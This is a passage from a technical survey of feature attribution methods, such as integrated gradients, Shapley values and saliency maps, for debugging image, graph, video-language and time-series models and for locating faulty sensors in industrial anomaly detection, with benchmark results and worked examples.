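Logic-based methods answer more directly with contrastive explanations, which are the smallest sets of features that could change the prediction if they took other values. In the example, the only such set is x₁ by itself. Marques-Silva and Huang trace part of the underlying mathematics to Reiter's work on diagnosing circuits, and as in circuit diagnosis, there can be several candidates to choose between. The guarantees of logic-based methods also take a lot of computation for complex models. They cover every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur, so a feature can count as relevant only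 because of an impossible input.

### Tests with a known answer

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because it is hard to tell a faulty attribution method from a faulty model. Researchers can also get around this difficulty by testing the methods on white-box models, which they build by hand so that they know the decision rule and hence the correct attribution.

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 white-box models that each detect a particular group of atoms, or motif, in a molecule. The models are graph neural networks, which treat atoms as points and bonds as links, and pass messages between neighbouring atoms over several layers. A final step, the readout, combines the results into one output. The researchers set all the weights by hand, then tested each network on molecules with its motif and on more than five million without it, and found no errors.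 Earlier work by Monti and colleagues used hand-coded classifiers on artificial graphs, while WOMBAT uses real molecules.

Each network had two versions with different readouts. The maximum readout returns the strongest sign of the motif anywhere in the molecule. The bounded readout combines the evidence from all atoms and never exceeds 1. With a threshold of 0.5, both versions classified every test molecule correctly.

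Matuszek and colleagues then measured how well seven methods ranked the motif's atoms above the others. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen atom in the motif ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last three methods in the table were designed for graph networks and look for an important part of the graph.

| Method | Maximum readout | Bounded readout |
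|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

Integrated gradients improved more than the averages show. The number of motifs for which it ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule rose from one of 14 with the maximum readout to 11 with the bounded readout. The plain gradient fell to chance with the bounded readout, because the bounded output is flat once the network has detected the motif.

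A molecule with two copies of a motif shows where the difference comes from. Let a and b be the strength of the evidence for each copy, from 0 to 1. In simplified form, the maximum readout is max(a, b) and the bounded readout is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Integrated gradients raises a and b together from 0 to 1. With the bounded readout, each copy receives an attribution of 1/2. The maximum has no defined gradient where a and b are equal, which they are along the whole path. The software assigns the whole gradient to one copy, and the atoms in the other receive nothing.

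This is consistent with implementation invariance, which requires equal attributions only when two networks give equal outputs for every possible input. The two readouts classify whole molecules the same way, but they are different functions. When a and b are both 1/2, the simplified versions return 1/2 and 3/4. The maximum readout in WOMBAT can also exceed 1, so the two readouts can give different outputs even for a real molecule that they classify the same way.

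Matuszek and colleagues also produced a large change in the attributions without changing the readout. They rebuilt one network with six layers instead of one, using the added layers to pass redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. The new network followed the same rule and gave the same outputs on real molecules. Integrated gradients had ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested with the original network, but did so in only 7.6% of them with the new one. The two networks differ only on inputs such as half-present atoms, which never occur in real data but make up most of the path that integrated gradients follows. Integrated gradients can therefore give different explanations for two models that have the same outputs on every real molecule.

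Half-present atoms also explain some errors in the original networks. One network has to recognise a nitrogen atom attached to certain carbon atoms, and it uses separate circuits for nitrogen atoms with three and four carbon neighbours. In some molecules the fourth carbon is not part of the motif. The network finds the motif with or without this carbon, but when the carbon is only partly present, neither circuit works properly and the output can drop to zero. Near the end of the path, the output therefore rises as the carbon becomes fully present, and integrated gradients gives the carbon credit. For this motif, about 15% of the rankings were imperfect.

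Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT to rank attribution methods, since hand-built networks can't show how common these failures are in trained ones. Their test of a more conventional graph network, built to detect molecules that contain both a fluorine atom and a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen, supports the warning. The plain gradient came first this time, with a score of 0.79, while integrated gradients scored 0.71 and Shapley value sampling 0.65. One reason for the low scores was that the network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, the same as a masked atom, so integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling gave the oxygen no credit, although the rule depends on it.

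## Finding bugs in image models

A single pixel rarely means anything, unlike the features in a table or a molecule, which usually have names. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers, so software displays their attributions as a heat map, often called a saliency map. A person then judges by eye whether the map highlights something sensible.

Many methods group pixels into patches, which makes the map easier to read but can change the result. Suppose a model returns 1 only when three particular pixels are all present, two of them in patch P and one in patch Q. If the features are pixels, each of the three has a Shapley value of 1/3, so those in P receive 2/3 in total, but if the features are patches, P and Q each receive 1/2 because both are necessary. Someone looking for a bug could therefore see P as the main cause or as one of two equal causes, depending on how the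 software divided the picture.

### Randomising the model

A map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that an edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to the maps from some attribution methods.

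"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. It replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output back to the input. It also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

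Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed the maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse heat map. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also barely changed.

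With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero.

This happens because, with a black baseline, each pixel's attribution is its brightness multiplied by an average slope. Randomising the weights changes the slopes but not the brightness. If the slopes are random numbers between −1 and 1, a pixel with a brightness of 0.9 will have an attribution nine times as large in magnitude, on average, as a pixel with a brightness of 0.1. The picture therefore remains visible in the map even when the network's weights are random.

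In another check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but their integrated gradients maps still showed recognisable digits.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned how much these checks prove. They pointed out that a picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a good map might highlight it for both a trained and an untrained network. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one.

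Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise does very well on the randomisation test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also argued that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to a lake in the background, randomising the layers above cannot make the lake affect the output. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers, randomising one layer can leave the class scores largely unchanged.

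The result can also depend on how the maps are compared. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of the network VGG16 and compared maps from the SplitLRP method before and after. Their rank correlation was about 1.00, which suggests no change, but their structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures look, was only about 0.45 to 0.56.

Researchers still use the randomisation checks on vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and pass information between them. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) both report that the maps from their new methods changed substantially. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer that produces its own map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new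 maps was still 0.963, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what would be expected by chance. Integrated gradients maps changed the most by cosine similarity, which fell to 0.628.

The warning against judging maps by eye has therefore held up better than the original ranking of methods. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for a particular task. Binder and colleagues' lake example suggests that even the requirement that maps change needs some care.

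### Deleting pixels and retraining

Deletion tests measure more directly whether the pixels a map scores highest matter to the model. The tester removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the model's confidence or accuracy falls. Insertion tests start from a blank or blurred image and add the highest-scoring pixels first. In a deletion test that replaced patches with blurred copies, Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation clearly outperformed both the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of what the randomisation checks suggested.

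As with ablation, though, the model may fail only because the altered images are unrealistic. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered pictures still contained most of the useful information.

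"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR). For each attribution method, the tester removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A lower accuracy means the method found more of the useful pixels.

Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on an artificial example with 16 features, only four of them informative. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

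On three large image datasets, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both score each pixel in several noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes their variance.

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model, so it can mislead anyone diagnosing the original. Suppose an X-ray model predicts age from a hospital tag, although the bones contain the same information. If the tester removes the tag and retrains the model, the new model can learn to use the bones, and accuracy may not fall. A map that correctly identified the tag would then get a poor score.

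The test also favours blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random ways of deleting half of each bird photograph. A retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when scattered pixels were deleted, but only 28.2% when a single rectangle was deleted, because neighbouring pixels could no longer fill in for the missing ones. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as much better, although neither deletion used any information about a model.

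Blurring a map before the test cannot add information about the model, but it also improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It helped in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant that removes pixels differently. A good score therefore shows that removing the pixels the map ranked highest destroyed useful information, but not that the original model relied on them.

### Planting bugs on purpose

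To test attribution as a debugging tool, researchers can put a known bug into a model and see whether the maps reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, did this with 15 methods, including integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. They considered defects in the training data, in the model's weights, and in the inputs it receives after training:

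| Bug | How they planted it | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest | They highlighted the background |
| Mislabelled training examples | Swapped 10% of the "bird" and "dog" labels | They looked similar whether an image had the right or wrong label in training |
| Reset weights | Randomised a trained network from the output backwards | Guided backpropagation and several related methods barely responded to changes in the higher layers |
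| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on digits, animals or ImageNet | They often looked like maps from a model trained on clothing |

The network classified 97% of backgrounds "correctly" with no animal in the picture, which confirmed that the background bug was present. The researchers scored the maps by comparing them with two targets. One gave equal weight to the whole background and none to the animal. Against this target, integrated gradients had an SSIM of 0.70, LIME 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done well in ROAR, scored only 0.063 and 0.075.

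The other target gave more weight to the parts of the background that the same method highlighted when the animal was absent. All 15 methods then scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad scored highest. This target is more realistic, since a model may not use every patch of sky equally, but it is easier to match because it comes partly from the method under test. The results are good evidence that the maps reflected the background, but they do not reliably rank the methods.

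For mislabelled examples, the researchers trained one model with an image's correct label and another with the wrong one, then compared the maps for that image. The SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods. A dog's face may be the most informative part of a picture whether the picture is labelled "dog" or "bird", so a map of where the evidence is cannot show that the label is wrong.

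The maps for unfamiliar inputs were misleading in a different way, because someone looking at them might not notice that two models relied on different pixels. For clothing pictures, the integrated gradients maps from a clothing model and an ImageNet model had an SSIM of 0.67, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was about zero.

### Whether people notice the bug

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and maps from one of three methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings included:

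| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled training examples | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected the models with reset weights or unfamiliar inputs. But for these bugs and for mislabelled examples, they mostly based their judgement on the model's wrong predictions and rarely on the maps. The spurious background was the one bug the maps had clearly revealed, and participants were less sure about the model with this bug. Most said the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as that of the model with no bug.

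It may have been unusually easy to rely on the predictions for dogs, because many people can recognise a breed. The researchers note that people might use the maps more in a field where they cannot judge the answer themselves. These people might also find it harder to tell whether a highlighted region is suspicious.

### Confirming a shortcut and discovering one

The sky and bamboo experiment tested whether maps could reveal a background that the researchers already knew about, but an engineer often does not know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this harder problem using models trained to rely on one of three shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

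They first checked that each model used its shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that the model had put in other classes, and counted how often the prediction changed to the class associated with the shortcut. Models that relied on a shortcut switched more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for normal models.

When the image contained a tag or stripes, the attribution methods could highlight them. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal models, which did not rely on it. The table gives the SSIM between each map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

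| Method | Hand: relies on tag | Hand: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, integrated gradients highlighted the tag almost equally well for the model that relied on it and the model that didn't. The plain gradient highlighted it slightly better for the model that didn't. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the tag as a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

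A shortcut is even harder to discover if the inspected images don't contain it. Suppose a model adds 1 to its score when a tag is present. For an untagged image and an untagged baseline, integrated gradients and SHAP both give zero attribution to the place where the tag would appear, because the image and baseline don't differ there. If the baselines come from training data that includes tagged images, SHAP gives that place a negative attribution. This is a clue to the shortcut, but the user would see only a highlighted patch of empty background.

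Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, using the dog photographs. In half of the conditions, the researchers explicitly warned participants about possible shortcuts. SmoothGrad users gave a model with a shortcut a median rating of 3 out of 5 with or without the warning, compared with 4 for a normal model. The maps may have made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user specifies in advance.

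To confirm a suspected shortcut, the researchers advise choosing images that contain it and explaining the score for the class associated with it. Someone who already suspects a tag can also add it to other images and count how many predictions change, which is how the researchers established whether a model relied on it. This test measures the reliance directly and avoids the false alarms in the table. An engineer who confirms the shortcut can then retrain the model on cleaner data or edit the filters that detect the shortcut.

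Attribution maps are more useful for suggesting what to test. They work best when the shortcut is visible and the user examines images that contain it, including ones the model gets right. For example, "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, used it to show that a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them. Snow is easy to see and most people know it isn't part of a wolf, but a slight blur or an unfamiliar mark on an X-ray is much easier to miss.

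Newer and larger networks do not necessarily produce clearer maps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) tested whether maps from larger models matched the object's location more closely, and found no consistent improvement. However, this measure can mislead in debugging, because if a model identifies wolves by snow, an accurate map would highlight the snow and score badly.

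### Video and language

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures or videos, so their features include words. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) gave six of these models multiple-choice questions about videos and estimated how much each frame and each word contributed to the model's score for the correct option. They treated each frame and each word as one feature in the Shapley calculation, and removed frames by blacking them out and words by replacing them with spaces.

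They then added up the absolute attributions for the video, the question and the answer options, and compared these shares with the effect of removing each part entirely. These are the results for two models on 50 questions from EgoSchema, a set of videos filmed from the wearer's point of view:

| Part | LLaVA-Video: share | LLaVA-Video: accuracy without it | VideoLLaMA3: share | VideoLLaMA3: accuracy without it |
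|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 15% | 46% | 30% | 44% |
| Question | 15% | 76% | 14% | 64% |
| Answer options | 70% | 14% | 56% | 22% |

With all inputs present, the models scored 72% and 70%, and guessing would give 20%. For LLaVA-Video, the video and the question had equal shares, but removing the video lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, while removing the question did not lower it (the apparent gain of 4 points is only two questions). The shares can mislead partly because they count effects in both directions, so words that raise the correct option's score and words that lower it both add to the total. A change in that score also need not change which option the model chooses.

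In the models that accept many frames, the average frame contributed much less than the average word. Pollard and Wray take this as evidence that the models underuse video, but some of the gap may come from repetition. If any one of 64 nearly identical frames is enough to answer a question, each receives 1/64 of the credit, however important the video is as a whole. Treating the whole video as one feature would avoid this problem but would not show which moments mattered.

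The experiment did uncover a fault, though perhaps more in the benchmark than in the models. A model that can answer most questions without reading them is probably choosing the option that best matches the video. Pollard and Wray tried to make this harder by adding ten wrong options taken from other questions. On EgoSchema, removing the video then lowered VideoLLaMA3's score by 40 points instead of 26, but removing the question still lowered it by only 6. On LVBench, a set of much longer videos, the drop from removing the question grew from 8 points to 18, while the drop from removing the video shrank from 20 to 15.

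## Explaining time-series models and locating anomalous sensors

A time-series model takes a grid of numbers, with a row for each channel (such as a sensor) and a column for each moment. Few people could tell by eye whether a saliency map of such a grid looks right, because the grid isn't recognisable in the way a photograph is. An advantage of sensor data is that engineers can test an attribution method by tampering with a known sensor and checking whether the method finds it.

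### What makes time series difficult

A feature here is one sensor's reading at one moment, so a window of 50 readings from each of 51 sensors contains 2,550 features. Neighbouring readings depend heavily on each other. The water level in a tank a second ago nearly determines the level now, so replacing one reading with an average can create a jump that no real tank could produce. Shapley values also divide the credit among neighbouring readings that carry the same information, so each gets only a small share, as happens with near-identical video frames.

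Zero is also a poor stand-in for missing information. In raw data it may mean that a valve is closed. Engineers often rescale each channel so that its average is zero, and a zero baseline then hides a sensor stuck at its average reading.

The order of the readings can matter more than any single value. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) gives the example of a trading model that recommends selling just after a price peaks, and that needs three consecutive prices to detect the peak. Suppose the prices are 3, 5 and 4, and the model returns 1 for "sell" and 0 otherwise. Shapley values calculated with either of two baselines don't show that the model responded to the shape of the series. With a baseline of three zeros, the middle price has a Shapley value of 1, because a 5 between two zeros is also a peak. With a baseline of three 5s, the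 middle price has a value of 0 and its neighbours have 1/2 each, because both have to fall below 5 to create a peak.

Integrated gradients has a further problem with this example. With a zero baseline, its path shrinks all three prices together, so they still form a peak (1.5, 2.5 and 2, for instance). *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) points out that such a path never shows how the model's output changes when the relationship between past and present values breaks down. The shrunken series may also be unlike anything in the training data.

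### A benchmark with known answers

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 artificial datasets in which they knew where the class information was. Each example had 50 channels and 50 time steps of random data. In most of the datasets, they marked the class by adding 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracting 1 for the other. The block could be in the middle, change position, or cover only a few channels or time steps.

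They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks to more than 95% accuracy and explained them with ten methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling. To test the explanations, they replaced the highest-scoring cells with new values drawn from the distribution that generated the data. This kept the altered examples realistic, whereas deletion tests on photographs usually produce unrealistic images.

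The methods often found the right moments but not the right channels. When one cell scored highly, almost every other channel at that moment did too, so an engineer could use the map to see when something happened but not which sensor to inspect. In many cases, removing the top-scoring cells reduced accuracy little more than removing randomly ranked ones. The type of network affected the results more than the attribution method did. When Ismail and colleagues treated the whole grid as a picture and gave it to an image network, the maps were much more accurate. The researchers could not explain mathematically why mixing time and channels causes the problem.

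A network may not need every informative cell, so a method that misses some of them is not necessarily wrong. Highlighting dozens of channels that contain only noise is harder to justify.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores moments and channels separately. It blanks out each moment and measures how much the attribution map changes. For the moments that matter most, it then does the same with each channel and multiplies the two scores. On one convolutional network, this raised the plain gradient's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. A perfect score is 1, so the rescaled maps were still poor. They also took far more computation than the plain gradient. *WinTSR* (2024) develops a windowed version and tests it on newer networks.

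### Learning which readings to keep

Dynamask, the method that Crabbé and van der Schaar propose, looks for the smallest set of readings that preserves the model's output:

1. Give every cell a mask value between 0 and 1.
2. Blend each reading with the average of nearby readings from the same channel. A mask value of 1 leaves the reading unchanged, and 0 replaces it with the local average.
3. Run the model on the blended series and measure how far its output has moved.
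4. Adjust the mask by gradient descent to reduce that difference, with a penalty that pushes a chosen fraction of the mask values towards 1 and the rest towards 0.
5. Try different fractions and keep the smallest one that reproduces the output closely enough.

Blending readings with their local average flattens peaks and sudden changes, so the mask can detect when a model depends on those peaks and changes. But if a sensor is stuck at a wrong constant value, its local average is that same value. Blending then leaves the readings unchanged, so the mask can drop them without affecting the model's output, even if they caused the failure.

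Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested Dynamask on a white-box model that adds up the squares of certain readings and ignores the others. Nearly all the readings highlighted by Dynamask and integrated gradients were relevant, but Dynamask had a higher recall score, at 0.58 against 0.14 when only a few channels mattered. Part of this gap comes from how the test treats small scores. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients scores each relevant reading as its square, so a reading of 0.3 gets a hundredth of the score of a reading of 3. Dynamask pushes both scores towards 1.

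The next test of Dynamask used a trained recurrent network and data with three channels, only one of which determined the label at any moment. Dynamask marked 32% of the readings as important, close to the correct share of one third, while integrated gradients marked 87%. The gap was small when the methods were compared only on how well they ranked the readings, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.85 for Dynamask and 0.79 for integrated gradients. Much of Dynamask's advantage therefore comes from clearly separating important readings from unimportant ones.

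A successor by Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, learns the replacement values as well as the mask.

### Keeping part of the series intact

Jang and colleagues adapt integrated gradients instead. Their method, TIMING, picks random stretches of the series and lowers the readings in them to zero, leaving the other readings unchanged. It calculates integrated gradients for the lowered readings and averages the results over many random choices. It makes a new random choice at each point along the path, which avoids repeating the whole calculation for each choice.

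TIMING's attributions don't satisfy completeness. For example, the function x₁ × x₂ has an output of 6 at (2, 3). If the method lowers only x₁ to 0, x₁ receives all 6. If it lowers both inputs to 0, x₁ receives 3. When each case occurs half the time, x₁ receives 4.5 on average. The same is true of x₂, so the attributions add up to 9 instead of 6.

Jang and colleagues also object to the usual deletion test, which removes all the top-scoring readings at once. If one reading raises the predicted probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both may leave the probability unchanged, even though both readings affect it. They instead remove readings one at a time and add up the sizes of the changes.

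The choice of test reversed the ranking on hospital records, where a model predicted whether patients would die. Enguehard's mask method did better than integrated gradients and TIMING under the usual test, but under the new one it scored 0.204, against 0.342 for integrated gradients and 0.366 for TIMING. The difference between the last two is about one standard error. TIMING's lead was much larger on data from boilers (1.578 against 0.752) and negligible on data from freezers (0.409 against 0.405).

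These scores show that the chosen readings affect the model, but TIMING did less well at finding the readings that determined the label in artificial data. On one such dataset its recall was 0.434, almost the same as that of integrated gradients, while Enguehard's method reached 0.745. Jang and colleagues reply that a model does not have to use the readings that generated the label.

### Finding the sensor that someone tampered with

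Locating an anomaly is a more direct test of diagnosis, because the correct answer is the faulty sensor and not just whatever influenced the model. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, assembled 156 manipulations of known sensors and actuators (devices such as valves and pumps). Attacks that operators had staged on two real water systems provided 67 of them, and a simulated chemical plant provided the other 89. The detection models predict the next reading of every channel and raise an alarm when the total error is too large.

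The simplest way to find the manipulated channel is to pick the one with the largest prediction error. An earlier study reported that this worked for eight of ten attacks. On the larger collection, it identified the right channel for at most 39% of the detected manipulations, whichever detector was used.

Attribution methods did no better when applied at the moment of the alarm. The table shows the manipulated channel's average position in the ranking for one detector, a convolutional network. A value of 0.1 means a tenth of the way down. LEMNA is a relative of LIME designed for security problems.

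| Method | At the alarm | Window starting with the anomaly | Same window, anomalies the detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.334 |
| Plain gradient | 0.257 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.106 |

Integrated gradients did not outperform the plain gradient. SHAP and LEMNA were at a disadvantage because they need a single output to explain. Fung and colleagues used them to explain the prediction for the channel with the largest error, rather than the alarm itself.

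Timing explains much of the failure, because the window still contains mostly normal data if the alarm sounds early, and the rest of the plant has already reacted if it sounds late. In one attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor shut down a filtration sequence, and the detector took more than 100 seconds to respond. By then, many healthy channels had drifted from their expected values. Every attribution method did better when the window started with the anomaly, but an operator doesn't know when the anomaly began.

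*From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) describes a similar chain of events at a water plant. An attacker holds a tank's level reading at a low value, the controllers act on the false reading, and the tank overflows. The paper's attribution method links the plant's parts but doesn't identify which part affects which, so the analyst has to work out cause and effect from the control logic and the order of events.

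A list of suspect channels can be useful even if it sometimes omits the responsible one, provided the list is long enough. Fung and colleagues asked seven operators to rate hypothetical lists from 1 to 5. A list of two channels that omitted the responsible one 40% of the time scored 2.0 on average, and a list of 20 that omitted it 10% of the time scored 3.1.

### How a healthy sensor gets the blame

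A healthy sensor can receive a high score even if the fault doesn't affect it. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, show this with a value function that is higher for rarer readings. For a set of sensors S, v(S) is −ln f(S), where f(S) is the probability density of their combined readings in normal operation.

If the sensors are independent, the density of a set of readings is the product of the individual densities, so its logarithm is a sum. Adding sensor i to any set then raises the set's value by the same amount, v(i). The Shapley value is an average of these increases, so it also equals v(i). For 20 sensors, the full formula covers more than a million subsets but gives the same result as this single term. In simulations with 20 million samples, tests based on the Shapley value and on v(i) had identical error rates.

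The two can differ sharply when the sensors depend on each other. For two sensors, the Shapley value of sensor 1 is:

φ₁ = ½ v(1) + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

The part in brackets measures how surprising sensor 1's reading is, given sensor 2's. Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and added a constant error to sensor 2 only. As the error grew, the probability that the Shapley test flagged sensor 1 as faulty approached one.

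Suppose both sensors normally vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Sensor 1 reads 0, but a fault makes sensor 2 read 5. Given that reading, sensor 1 should read about 4, give or take 0.6, so its reading of 0 looks 6.7 standard deviations too low. Leaving out constants, the surprise is 6.7²/2, or about 22, and half of that goes to sensor 1. Its score is therefore 11, compared with an average of 0.5 in normal operation. Because the score grows with the square of the error, a large enough fault in sensor 2 will push sensor 1's score past any fixed threshold. The single term v(1) doesn't depend on sensor 2, so its rate of false alarms about sensor 1 stays the same however large the fault in sensor 2 is.

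Sensor 2 still has the higher Shapley value in this example, at about 24. With two sensors, the difference between the Shapley values always equals the difference between v(1) and v(2), so ranking the sensors by Shapley value gives the same order as ranking them by v(1) and v(2). It is a mistake to treat a large Shapley value as evidence that a particular sensor is faulty.

The single term also has a weakness. If sensor 1 reads −1.5 and sensor 2 reads 1.5, neither reading is unusual alone, but the combination almost never occurs. The mismatch shows that something is wrong, but with only two sensors we can't tell which reading is wrong.

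### Using the other sensors as context

When there are several sensors, the others can help show what one sensor would normally read. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) find, for each sensor, three periods of normal operation in which the other sensors behaved much as they do now. They substitute the sensor's readings from those periods and measure how far the anomaly score falls. This resembles the correction test from the first section, but uses normal readings from similar conditions in place of the correct value.

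They tested two versions, which search for similar periods in different compressed representations of the data. The table shows the average share of the sensors responsible for the anomaly that each method ranked in its top three. The first row shows what a random ranking would achieve.

| Method | Water plant, 51 channels | Computer system, 10 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.059 | 0.300 |
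| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.311 |
| ShaTS, a Shapley method for time series | 0.393 | 0.915 |
| Conditional, autoencoder version | 0.537 | 0.948 |
| Conditional, UMAP version | 0.481 | 0.956 |

KernelSHAP did no better than chance on either system. The conditional method did much better, but locating a fault remained harder than detecting one. The detector used for the water plant had a recall of 0.90, while the best method for locating faults missed nearly half of the sensors responsible. Context also becomes less reliable as a fault spreads, because the other sensors' readings may no longer resemble those from any normal period.

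### Industrial cases

Mishra and colleagues also applied their method to a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. They checked the results against past anomalies that experts had annotated and against artificial errors they had added to chosen sensors, and they report that the method consistently found the sensors responsible. Both checks compare the results with known causes, although the causes of the past anomalies are known only from the experts' diagnoses.

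The evidence from chemical processing is weaker. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network to recognise faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. They knew what each fault was, but judged the attributions by whether they made sense for the part of the plant the fault affected.

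One fault changed the temperature of the water entering the reactor's cooling system. Integrated gradients and SHAP both highlighted the reactor temperature, the temperature of the water leaving the system and the cooling valve. These variables are plausible, but none of the plant's 53 variables records the temperature of the incoming water, so no attribution could have identified the cause directly. The valve was working properly and responding to the fault. The same three variables stood out for reactor faults in general, a group that includes a sticking cooling valve, so an engineer could not tell from them alone whether to repair the valve or check the water supply.

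When the composition of a feed stream varied, SHAP highlighted the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water, while integrated gradients again highlighted the reactor's cooling system. Gravanis and colleagues considered SHAP more informative because its variables had deviated further from normal. But a large deviation can be a symptom of a fault rather than its cause, and none of the highlighted variables measures the feed's composition.

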